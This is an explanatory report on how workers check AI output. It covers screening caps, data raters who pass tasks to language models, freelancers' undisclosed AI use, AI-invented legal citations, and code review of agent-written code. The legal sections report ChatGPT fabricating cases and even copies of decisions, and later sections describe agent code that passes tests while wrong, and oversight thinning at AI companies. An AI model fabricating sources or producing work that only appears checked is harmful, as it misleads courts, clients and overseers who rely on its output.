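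Results differed widely between laboratories. With AI, detection of high-grade abnormalities rose from 54% to 84% at one laboratory but fell from 87% to 78% at another. All four laboratories had detection rates between 78% and 87% with AI, so the system seems to have helped most where manual screening was weakest. The right amount of time per slide also depends on the tool, since reviewers working from a good selection of cells can do better in less time than reviewers searching the whole slide.

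Reviewing the AI's gallery of cell images works only if the AI selects the right cells. Hologic tested this on 30 abnormal slides, scanning each one nine times, and three cytologists found at least one abnormal image in every gallery. Thirty slides are too few to rule out a failure rate of several percent. When a gallery contains no abnormal cell, the screener can catch the error only by exploring the rest of the slide. Counting each case as half a slide allows 2.4 minutes for the whole case, including any such search.

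Murphy and colleagues had two pairs of cytologists and pathologists review the same 1,500 cases with Genius and with the older imaging system. The cytologists averaged 65 seconds per case with Genius and 133 with the older system. At 65 seconds each, 200 cases take 3.6 hours. The 200-case cap gives a screener more than twice the time these cytologists used, but it can't make anyone use the extra time to look more carefully.

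The faster reviews found 74 of the 87 cases the laboratory had originally called abnormal, compared with 66 using the older system, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviews with Genius agreed with the laboratory on 92% of negative cases, compared with 96% for the older system. The laboratory's usual workflow relied on the older system, so using its original diagnoses as the standard probably favoured that system. Two authors work for Hologic.

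In *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) later analysed about 512,000 cases from before and after the same laboratory adopted Genius in August 2024. Cytologists still reviewed about 750 cases a day in total, but the average number of cytologists fell from 10.4 to 8.1, and each one's daily load rose from 74.5 cases to 94.7. The laboratory therefore used the time saved mainly to operate with fewer cytologists, and a legal maximum workload leaves that decision to the employer.

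The share of abnormal results rose slightly after the change, which is reassuring because rushed screeners would be expected to find fewer abnormalities. But Weatherhead and colleagues did not compare the findings with biopsies, so some of the extra findings may be false alarms. One of the researchers also works for Hologic.

States can set lower caps. New York's current standard allows 80 gynecologic slides a day, or up to 96 for an experienced and accurate screener with the laboratory director's written approval. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (August 2026) proposed raising the basic cap to 100, the federal figure, and removing the provision for individual increases. California's cap was also 80 when Paxton wrote in 2010.

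### AI raters and the task timer

People who rate AI output also look for errors in a long series of items, but no comparable law protects their time. They score answers, compare responses and flag harmful content, usually for a contractor rather than the technology company that uses the ratings. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes their working conditions in the United States, based on a survey of 160 data workers and 15 interviews. The union's Alphabet branch carried out the research with TechEquity, an advocacy group.

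Some of these workers receive an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those who do felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Poor training makes a short time harder to meet, because an unfamiliar task takes longer to check.

Respondents earned a median wage of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. About two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. Someone on the median wage and hours who spent eight unpaid hours a week waiting would actually earn about $11.80 an hour.

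How strongly a timer discourages checking depends on what happens when a worker runs over. If a contractor pays $15 an hour but only for the estimated time, a task estimated at five minutes pays $1.25, and a worker who takes eight minutes to do it properly earns about $9.40 an hour. If the contractor pays for all the time worked but gives slow workers fewer tasks, careful checking puts future income at risk instead.

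The union also lists loss of access to work and unclear evaluation metrics among the workers' problems. Together, these could push workers to hurry even without an explicit penalty. A worker who doesn't know how the contractor judges accuracy can still see the timer, and keeping to it is the safest way to avoid trouble. The timer thus makes workers accountable for speed. In experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, making people accountable for speed reduced errors less than making them accountable for accuracy.

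The union campaigns for these workers, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond, so the survey's percentages may not apply to American data workers in general. Workers reported whether they had enough time, but the survey did not measure their accuracy. The report's claim that these conditions lead to riskier AI systems is plausible, given what happened when smear screeners sped up, but the survey does not test it.

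### When raters use AI themselves

A worker who is short of time can also give the task to a language model. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested how common this was on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. They asked workers to summarise abstracts, recorded their keystrokes and ran the summaries through a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text. They estimated that 33% to 46% of workers had used a language model.

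Language models summarise well, and Veselovsky and colleagues warned that their result might not apply to other kinds of work. The estimate also dates from the first months after such models became popular. Models have since become far more capable, which makes them more tempting to use and their output harder to recognise. Online workers also used language models in a more recent experiment by Almog and colleagues, but it gives no updated figure for crowd work as a whole.

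If raters pass their tasks to an AI model, a company that pays for human judgement may be getting one model's assessment of another. Collecting several ratings per item gives less protection than it appears to. Suppose 40% of raters use the same model, and the company takes the majority view of three raters. At least two of the three will use the model on about 35% of items, and its output will determine the result for those items. If the model misses the same errors as the system under review, the extra ratings will not reveal them.

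The planted errors that Yin and colleagues propose would only partly help. They expose raters who approve everything without reading it. But a rater who uses a model to check the work passes whenever the model detects the planted error, and may still miss the kinds of error that people were hired to find.

Using a language model is also a predictable response to these terms. If a task pays for five minutes of work but takes eight, it becomes worthwhile again when a model can do it in one. A buyer who bans language models but keeps the timer is asking workers to earn less per hour by following a rule that is hard to enforce.

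### A cap compared with a timer

A cap of 100 slides in eight hours allows a screener an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide, whereas a 4.8-minute timer limits a rater to that time on each task. A screener who meets ten difficult slides in a row can slow down and finish 85 that day without breaking any law, but a rater who meets ten difficult tasks must hurry, work unpaid or exceed the limit.

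A cap becomes a quota when an employer expects everyone to reach it. Moriarty had heard rumours of laboratory owners telling staff that they could not go home until they had finished 200 machine-assisted slides, although she knew of nobody who did this. The federal rule against using the maximum as a target addresses this danger, but its wording covers only the maximum itself, so it does not clearly prevent a laboratory from demanding a number just below it, such as 95 slides a day.

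The main objection to caps is that they raise costs and delay results. A laboratory with 1,000 manual slides a day needs ten full-time screeners if each reads 100 slides, but 12 or 13 if each reads 80. If it can't hire the extra screeners, its backlog grows by 200 slides a day, and patients with cancer wait longer for a diagnosis. Hiring is difficult. Murphy and colleagues cite a 38% fall between 2005 and 2022 in the number of cytologists taking a professional proficiency test. Some laboratory directors told Bredt that the 100-slide limit was arbitrary and that some screeners worked better at a faster pace.

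This objection matters more if the cap is what slows the work. At the laboratory that Weatherhead and colleagues studied, negative results took an average of 79 hours before the change to Genius and 65 hours afterwards, with the federal cap in force throughout. The busiest of the eight cytologists they tracked individually averaged about 123 cases a day after the change. A limit of 200 AI-assisted cases was probably not slowing that laboratory down, so raising it would have done little for patients. A cap of 80 that counted each AI-assisted case as a full slide would have slowed it considerably.

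A cap would also reduce the income of AI raters paid per task unless the price of each task rose, and the buyer might send the work to another country instead. A guaranteed minimum time per task, paid in full, would protect checking without lowering raters' income, but the buyer would get fewer ratings for the same money.

Enforcement would also be difficult. CLIA works partly because every laboratory must record each screener's slides and hours, including those at other laboratories, and inspectors can ask for the records. A rater who takes tasks from several platforms has no single employer to keep these records, and freelancers who set their own hours could exceed a limit without anyone noticing.

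## Freelancers and lawyers who work alone

Freelancers and lawyers in solo practice decide for themselves whether to use AI, how to check its output and how much time to spend checking. Usually nobody else reads the work before it reaches the client or the court. Because they have no manager to require or obstruct checking, how carefully they check depends largely on what they expect to lose if an error gets through.

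In the model by Huang and colleagues, the worker is penalized for every wrong result. A freelancer is penalized only for the errors that a client notices, because a client who sees nothing wrong pays in full. If the client notices a share $q$ of wrong results, the freelancer's effective stake is $q(b+\ell)$. The worker in the worked example had a stake of 14 and needed about 5.2 to start checking. A freelancer on the same terms would therefore check nothing if the client noticed fewer than about 37% of errors.

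### Using AI without mentioning it

Clients may not know that AI did the work. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, studied this on freelance platforms. They interviewed 41 freelancers and surveyed 100, put similar questions to 145 clients, and then asked 100 new freelancers to interpret AI policies the clients had written.

About 79% of the freelancers used AI, and they often called it essential for delivering acceptable work as fast as clients wanted. They thought clients cared more about deadlines than about how the work got done. One feared losing jobs to people overseas who charged half as much. Freelancers also treated the terms of a job as a hint about what the client would tolerate. One said that an order for 500 Excel tasks due by the following Wednesday, for example, would be "a clear green light for AI".

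A freelancer who spent five eight-hour days on that order would have 4.8 minutes to do and check each task. The freelancer can refuse the job or work through the weekend, but the client still sets the pace.

Of the 41 freelancers interviewed, 16 told clients about AI only if asked, three never told them and five always told them upfront. The rest decided case by case or described AI as a minor aid. Most thought AI too ordinary to mention, and few stayed silent because they feared the client's reaction. Nearly two thirds believed clients could usually recognise it anyway. One took a client's silence as permission. Clients were less sure, rating their confidence in detecting AI at 3.11 out of 5 on average. About 26% of clients expected freelancers to disclose AI use without being asked, but only 9% of freelancers said they would.

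This misunderstanding could leave the work unchecked. A client who thinks a person wrote a market report may look for typing errors and missing sections, but not for a plausible statistic that has no source. The freelancer may assume that the client has knowingly accepted AI work and will read it with that in mind. This is only a possibility, because Hwang and colleagues did not measure how carefully either side checked. Nine of the 41 freelancers reassured clients that they kept control of final decisions and accuracy checks, but the clients would have to trust them on this.

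Clients' written policies often failed to clear this up. Nearly all mentioned the worker's responsibilities, such as verifying output or reporting AI use to a manager, but many relied on vague phrases like "common sense" and "human judgment". Some told freelancers to keep AI out of final decisions, which does little about errors that enter a report during the research. Clients who banned AI expected freelancers to admit breaking the rule, but freelancers often reasoned that admitting it would only prove their misconduct. Clients with bans may therefore be the least likely to know that a document needs checking for AI errors.

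The freelancers expected to lose any dispute because they thought a client who objected to AI could end the contract or demand a refund, and the platform would probably side with the client. But none of them described a conflict over AI, and one said that losing the pay for a job matters less once the next contract arrives. For someone in that position, the expected loss is roughly one fee multiplied by a small chance of discovery.

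### From producing work to repairing it

Some clients now write a first draft with AI and hire a freelancer to fix it. Rajpal (2026, *From Producing to Validating*) argues that this is becoming a common kind of freelance job, and that clients pay less for it than they used to pay for original work. Paying for checking ought to improve human oversight, but Rajpal objects that clients think almost anyone can do the checking, although finding mistakes in fluent text takes skill and time.

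Translators went through the same change earlier. In post-editing, a translator corrects a machine's draft for less than the price of a new translation. In an invented example, the rate falls from 10 cents a word to 5, and careful correction takes 70% as long as translating from scratch, so hourly income falls by 29%. To earn as much per hour as before, the translator must finish in half the original time, and the easiest step to cut is comparing each sentence with the source. The translation may still read well without that step, so the client is unlikely to notice it was skipped.

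Rajpal also expects freelancers to lose skill because they spend time repairing drafts instead of writing or coding. If so, they would get worse at the checking that clients now hire them to do, as Gan and Gan's simulated staff did when they stopped practising. Rajpal's argument about where the market is going comes from a position paper that draws on an unfinished interview study and includes no measurements of pay or skill.

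Hasan (2026) heard similar accounts from 30 Bangladeshi freelancers interviewed between May and August 2025 for *Using the Tool That Replaces You*. Twenty-one used generative AI in their own work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 reported both. Hasan calls this an adoption bind. Each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but competitors and clients have the same tools, so the price of the work falls.

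One participant said that freelancers in his community used to have an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but that people now charged one to three. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then template sites and AI. Another participant said that clients justified low offers by saying, "I can do this with AI, too." A third said that AI could make a logo in 15 minutes at most. At two dollars a logo, that pays eight dollars an hour, but only four if the designer spends another 15 minutes making sure that each logo doesn't resemble an existing trademark.

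Only three of the 30 participants described price pressure directly, and most of the 30 were students whom Hasan recruited through personal networks and Facebook groups. The interviews therefore illustrate how prices can fall but can't establish how often that happens. In a case that points the other way, a web developer said that clients often build 60% to 70% of a software project with AI, get stuck, and then need a fairly senior developer to handle the rest. These clients can see that the software doesn't work, so they have a reason to pay someone who can fix it.

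Freelancers also have few people to ask for a second opinion. Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Upskilling with Generative AI*, surveyed 71 freelancers and interviewed 20 of them about learning new skills. They found that verifying what AI taught added to the freelancers' work, and that many freelancers hesitated to share knowledge with people competing for the same contracts. The study was about learning, but freelancers who hesitate to share knowledge with competitors are probably also reluctant to ask them to check a draft.

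### Price competition and the reward for checking

Clients rarely see a freelancer checking the AI's work. Careful checking earns the freelancer money only later, if at all, when good results lead to good ratings and the ratings bring more work. This reward shrinks if clients start to choose freelancers mainly on price.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, looked for such a change on Upwork, a large freelance platform. They followed 49,610 workers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. For each quarter, they used workers' self-descriptions, credentials, reputation on the platform and posted hourly rates to predict how many contracts each worker would win. They then calculated how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction, and compared how these contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in occupations that AI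 affects a lot, such as translation, and in those it hardly affects.

In the most exposed occupations, the contribution of the first three, together called human capital, fell by about 7.8% compared with unexposed occupations, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. In the last year of the data, the fall was 10.1% and the rise was 1.8%.

Part of the first result may simply reflect lower demand for some occupations, because a profile reveals a worker's occupation as well as their skill. When demand for translation falls, a profile that identifies someone as a translator predicts fewer contracts, however good the translator is. Siddiq and Zhang's further tests are more convincing because they compare workers with strong profiles to workers with weak ones. Strong profiles had always attracted more contracts, but in the most exposed occupations this advantage shrank by about 6% more than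 in unexposed ones, and by about 10% in the last year. Demand also shifted towards cheaper workers by about 8% in the last year, but the shift over the whole period was not statistically significant.

The study has no data on how carefully anyone worked, so any effect on checking is an inference. If a good reputation brings in less work than before, a freelancer gains less from the care that builds it. In the model, $b$ falls, and the worker checks less or stops. But reputation's measured contribution fell by only about 3% in the most exposed occupations, which would hardly change anyone's habits. The falling prices in Hasan's interviews could matter more, because they make time spent checking harder to afford.

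Clients may also correct their own hiring mistakes. Siddiq and Zhang cite earlier research in which clients first tried cheap workers with weak reputations, then moved to more reputable ones after bad results. That would reward careful work again where failure is obvious, such as in software that crashes. It would do little where errors are hard to notice, such as in a translated contract with one wrong clause that the client may not discover for years.

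### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have more reason than most freelancers to check the AI's work. A lawyer who signs a court filing is personally responsible for it and can lose money, clients or the right to practise. The filing also goes to an opponent whose job is to find fault with it. Courts still keep finding citations to cases that don't exist, even though a citation is easy to look up.

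The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the other side asked about the decisions, the lawyers defended them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly.

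Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, has collected such decisions since April 2025. His database had 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, along with a few in which AI use remained unproven. Some entries record only a warning.

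Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries on October 12, 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. People who represent themselves have a lot at stake but often lack the training to recognise a bad citation or the tools to look it up. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

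The overall number of cases has started to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by November 23. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If that is right, lawyers may be checking no more than before. The model predicts that lawyers would check less as the AI improves, and the errors that remain may be harder to spot. AI's legal mistakes also include arguments that quietly hurt the client (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), and an opponent has no reason to report those.

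Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. Courts receive an enormous number of filings, and nobody knows how many lawyers used AI, found an invented citation and removed it. The database therefore shows only that personal liability sometimes isn't enough to make lawyers check.

### Do small practices make more of these errors?

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or probably caused. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 90% were small: 65 were solo practices and 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers.

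Small practices appear in these cases no more often than we would expect from their share of all law firms, so the cases are not strong evidence that working alone is dangerous. Above the Law's *Stat of the Week Small Law Is Huge* (2015) cites American Bar Association data showing that 95% of law firms had 20 lawyers or fewer.

Counting firms is misleading too, because a firm of 1,000 lawyers has far more opportunities to make a mistake than a firm of one. Comparing numbers of lawyers is better. The State Bar of California's *Bar Brief 3* reports that 21% of the state's lawyers practise alone and 37% work in law firms, with most of the rest in companies and government. The middle column below is based only on solo and law-firm lawyers.

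| Practice | Share of firms in Pfefferkorn's cases | Share of California lawyers in private practice | Share of all US law firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 51% | 36% | Not given |
| Solo or small firm | 91% (up to 25 lawyers) | 63% (up to 10) to 76% (up to 50) | 95% (up to 20) |

The first column leaves out two government offices, so its figures are slightly higher than Pfefferkorn's. By this measure, solo lawyers appear about 1.4 times as often as their numbers would predict, and lawyers in larger firms appear much less often than predicted. California may differ from the rest of the country, and the size bands don't quite match.

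Solo lawyers' 51% share of these cases is best compared with their share of court filings, but nobody seems to have published filings by size of practice. Many lawyers in large firms draft contracts and rarely go to court, and those who litigate often share one filing among several people. A solo lawyer with a busy court practice may sign dozens of filings a month. If solo lawyers submit half of all lawyers' court filings, their error rate is about average. If they submit a quarter, they make these errors about three times as often per filing as other lawyers. The available figures don't show which is closer to the truth.

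Courts also see only the errors that someone catches. A large firm's opponent is often another large firm with the staff to look up every citation, which would make large firms' errors more likely to be caught. Pfefferkorn thinks heavy caseloads and too little support make AI especially tempting for small practices. This is plausible, but the counts alone don't prove it.

### One lawyer's signature

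In *Ibach v. Stewart* (April 2026), the Supreme Court of Alabama held one lawyer, Hall, responsible for a brief full of invented citations in a dispute over a family trust. In *Alabama Supreme Court drops the gavel on lawyer who apparently used AI*, Brauner reports the court's finding that a supposed Nebraska appeal was really an Iowa criminal case. The court also found that a quotation attributed to an Illinois trust case came from a withdrawn Indiana ruling, and that its page reference led to a Massachusetts tax case.

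Anyone who tried to open these cases would have found the problem within minutes. Hall apologised and reported himself to the state's disciplinary body for lawyers, but Brauner writes that he apparently used AI for the apology too. If so, even the prospect of punishment did not make him write the apology himself.

The court ordered Hall to pay $17,200 of his opponent's legal fees and double the costs of the appeal, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Alabama Supreme Court Appellate Alert* (2026). It also barred him from filing anything more in that court unless another lawyer in good standing signs it too. Hall may have had colleagues who could have read the brief, but the court had previously required only his signature. Now a second lawyer, who also risks a penalty, must read and sign his filings there.

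The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit imposed a different penalty the same month. In *United States v. Farris*, a criminal defense lawyer appointed by the court admitted drafting the briefs with AI and not properly verifying the citations. The court removed the lawyer and refused to pay for the work on the appeal, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*. Vaquill adds that the lawyer had used CoCounsel, a tool made for lawyers, and that the court warned that such tools can still produce errors.

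Losing the whole fee is a larger penalty than most lawyers face. Vaquill found a payment of more than one dollar in only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, and the median payment was $3,000. It found a professional sanction in 116 of the entries.

By a rough calculation, a $3,000 penalty alone gives a lawyer little financial reason to check citations. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, each takes five minutes to check, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Checking the brief costs $500. Suppose also that one unchecked brief in 20 contains an invented citation and that someone notices half of these. The expected penalty for not checking is $3,000 divided by 40, or $75. A lawyer who cared only about money would check only if the penalty exceeded $20,000. If better AI cut the error rate to one brief in 100, the penalty would have to exceed $100,000.

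These numbers are invented, and most lawyers also care about their clients, their reputation and their licence. But the calculation suggests that making checks cheaper could work better than raising fines. Hicks describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a non-profit, that help people check AI's legal work against real court records. If such a tool cut the time for a check from 100 minutes to ten, the check would cost $50, and a penalty of $2,000 would be enough. A quick search can confirm that a case exists, but someone still has to read the case to see whether it supports the argument.

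Lawyers' own explanations suggest that some who "work alone" still delegate to assistants. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collects what lawyers told judges. They mentioned emergencies, carelessness, computer problems and pressure to take on more cases, but most often they blamed their assistants. They were trying to avoid punishment, so their accounts may be self-serving. Lawyers who truthfully blamed an assistant had, like the freelancers' clients, received a document without knowing that AI had written part of it. An assistant is another person who can use AI, and adds a check only if the assistant or the lawyer opens the cited cases.

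### Five signatures at a large firm

Butler Snow, a large American law firm, had more people available, but five of its lawyers signed a motion for the Alabama Department of Corrections that cited fake cases. According to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*, Matthew Reeves, a partner and assistant practice group leader, said the citations came from his use of ChatGPT. In July 2025, Judge Anna Manasco held three of the five responsible: the practice group leader, a lawyer who had helped draft the motion, and Reeves.

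Reeves admitted he had not confirmed the citations, and no other signer stopped the motion. The firm said his use of AI broke its policy. Colleagues may have felt little need to check a partner's additions, or been reluctant to. A firm that relies on senior lawyers to review junior ones has no obvious reviewer when a partner makes the error.

Manasco thought the case called for more than the "reprimands and modest fines" that had become common. According to Alabama Political Reporter's *Judge sanctions Alabama lawyers over fake AI citations in filing* (2025), she removed the three lawyers from the case and ordered them to show her decision to every client, judge and opposing lawyer, and to every lawyer in their Huntsville office. She also observed that small penalties have little effect when a client learns of the misconduct but keeps the lawyer, as the Department of Corrections had done.

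After a judge found the problem, Butler Snow hired another firm, Morgan Lewis, to review the citations the five lawyers had filed since April 2023 in Alabama's federal courts and the appeals court above them. Twenty-eight lawyers went through more than 2,400 citations. A solo lawyer could hardly afford such a review, so a court that finds one bad brief from a solo practice may never learn whether there were others. Looking up the cases cited in one motion before filing it would have cost a tiny fraction as much as the review.

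Policies and training have failed elsewhere too. The Small Firm Brief, a newsletter, reports that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known American firms, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for fabricated citations in an emergency motion. The firm already had an AI policy, two compulsory training modules and a written instruction to verify everything. But an emergency motion leaves little time for checking, and a general instruction to verify doesn't make a particular person responsible for opening each case.

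### What a second reader adds

Adding a second reader may not catch more errors, because each may relax when the other is there. In the worked example, one worker catches 58% of the AI's errors. If a second person checks just as hard and is no more likely to miss the errors the first one missed than any others, the two together catch 82%. But if each relaxes and catches only 35%, the pair catches 58%, the same as one person working alone, at the cost of two salaries.

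Pfefferkorn's 114 cases involved 129 firms, partly because local lawyers sometimes filed briefs that another firm had drafted. The local lawyer may have assumed that the drafting firm had checked the citations, while the drafting firm knew that someone else would read the brief before it reached the court. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, though the cases don't show what each lawyer was thinking.

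A second reader is most useful with a separate task, such as opening every cited case and confirming that it supports the sentence citing it. The first reader's care doesn't replace that check, and anyone can later ask whether the second reader did it. A second signature is a weaker safeguard because a person can sign without reading, as the Butler Snow motion shows. The Alabama court's condition on Hall's future filings has the same weakness, but it may still work better because a lawyer who agrees to sign for someone with his record knows what to look for.

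Whether a firm pays for that second reading depends partly on who bears the penalty. In Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025), the judge publicly reprimanded a former senior counsel at another large firm, Gordon Rees, while the firm avoided court sanctions. If courts punish only the individual, the firm saves money by skipping the review and loses little beyond some embarrassment when a brief goes wrong. Other courts have made firms pay. In *Mata*, the court fined the firm as well as its lawyers, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* describes a case in which an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay a combined $59,500 to the opposing firm that found their fake citations. That payment also rewards the opponent for checking. A freelancer's client has no opponent to check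 the work, so the client must pay for a second reader or go without one.

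## Salaried engineers and office staff who review AI work

A salaried engineer earns the same this month whether a check takes five minutes or an hour, and usually has wide discretion over how to do it. Colleagues and automated tests can catch what the engineer misses, and few freelancers have that help. These conditions should favour careful checking, but AI agents now write code faster than anyone can read it, and an employer who keeps expecting more output can leave the engineer too little time to check it carefully.

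### How code review works

Engineers at software companies routinely checked each other's work long before AI. An engineer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, which shows the proposed changes line by line. Automated tests run the new code on sample inputs. A colleague reads the change, comments on it, and either approves it or asks for revisions. After approval, the engineer merges the change into the shared program.

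After a review, both the person who wrote the change and the person who read it understand it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite research in which reviewers named understanding the change as their main difficulty, and other research which found that participation in reviews predicted the number of defects after release.

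When an AI agent writes code, the engineer who submits it may be the first person to read it. If the engineer and the colleague who reviews it each rely on the other to read it carefully, neither will understand it.

### What developers read and what they skip

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. Twelve used agents every day, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work.

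Developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote anything. They listed things it must never delete, agreed on a plan with it, and split the work into pieces small enough to test separately. They rarely watched an agent work, and most never looked at its reasoning during the task. One developer found that correcting an agent midway didn't work, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

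How closely the developers read the finished code depended on its purpose. One read and approved every line of code for a larger system, because colleagues would rely on someone in meetings to know exactly how it worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration.

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts. Developers checked the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. They skimmed summaries and function names for anything odd. When they didn't know a technology, they trusted the agent because they had no way to judge its work. Even reading every line is a weak check for someone who can't judge the code. One developer, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reviewing every line and finding that they "looked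 legit".

The developers said they took these shortcuts partly because there was a lot of code, and they understood it less well than code they had written themselves. They also said that each time they asked for a fix, the agent might change something else, so they had to review everything again. If a change takes 30 minutes to read and the agent needs three attempts, the review takes an hour and a half.

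These are developers' own accounts of their checking, which they may misremember, as the airline pilots did.

### Errors that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people miss errors in an agent's code. The 36 participants all knew at least basic Python, and each was given six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two others it contained an error that the automatic checks caught, and in the remaining two it contained an error that the checks did not cover. The researchers told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

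In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Although rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors for which the researchers had results, or 39%.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
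| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but failed to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the error | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. Yet in 23 of those 29, the participant did some extra checking, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. An employer who only recorded whether people checked would have seen extra checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. Asking people about their confidence would not have helped much either, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the failures.

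Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners fixed 17%, although these groups had only seven and six people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the error.

Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how well their first three solutions had performed. The share of hidden errors they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They still checked about as often, but their checks were more likely to expose the error, and they were better at recognising it. Every participant got this feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

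A visible failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The 1 of 11 result comes from only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, so the real drop could be smaller.

Participants had little to lose, and one said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve more effort. An engineer who has to repair a failed system at night would probably try harder. But each task was a single function, with no queue of other changes, so people can miss most hidden errors even when they have little to review.

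### When the code outgrows its readers

Bodkin and colleagues argue that in AI research, the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it becomes too difficult for experts to understand. An engineer may be able to understand any change an agent makes but not have time to review them all.

Part of their evidence comes from the leading AI companies, which they describe as moving away from human code review. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

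Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has published a scale of AI adoption and places Anthropic at the third step, where automated reviews check the code and people intervene only for exceptions. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its research and development work as of August 2026. This means that Claude completed most of a task while a person supervised and approved the result, though a person can approve a result without understanding the work.

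Public software projects provide better data on how much code goes unread than remarks from a few employees at these companies. Bodkin and colleagues examined code reviews at 224 organisations that publish AI software. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI use. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their early-2024 level on those changes, and to 36% on changes with traces of AI use.

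If reviewers wrote the same number of comments on 2.8 times as much code, comments per line would fall to about 35% of their earlier level. The figures are therefore roughly consistent with human attention staying constant while the amount of code grew. Comments per line would also fall if the code needed fewer comments, for example because an AI reviewer had already dealt with the obvious problems. The number of comments isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

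### Explaining the work to an auditor

Bodkin and colleagues propose that companies test directly whether anyone understands the work. In their comprehension audits, independent auditors spend months inside an AI company with access to its code and plans. They choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, and study it without telling the people responsible. They then call those people to a meeting at short notice, to leave little time for cramming.

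The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. The team explains the design, how the important parts of the code behave, and the reasons for its decisions. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. At least one person must understand each important aspect. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the field already understands.

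The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company pauses every release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit loses its permission to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Individuals face no discipline, and the team can appeal to a review board.

If a quarter of a company's work would fail an audit, auditing 17 randomly chosen pieces gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

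The proposal fits Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for useful accountability, since staff know in advance that an expert may question them. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make people check more, but the evidence they cite, from Mosier and colleagues, is only a correlation. The chance of an audit would also be small, since a company that audited 17 of its 2,000 pieces of work a quarter would examine fewer than 1% of them.

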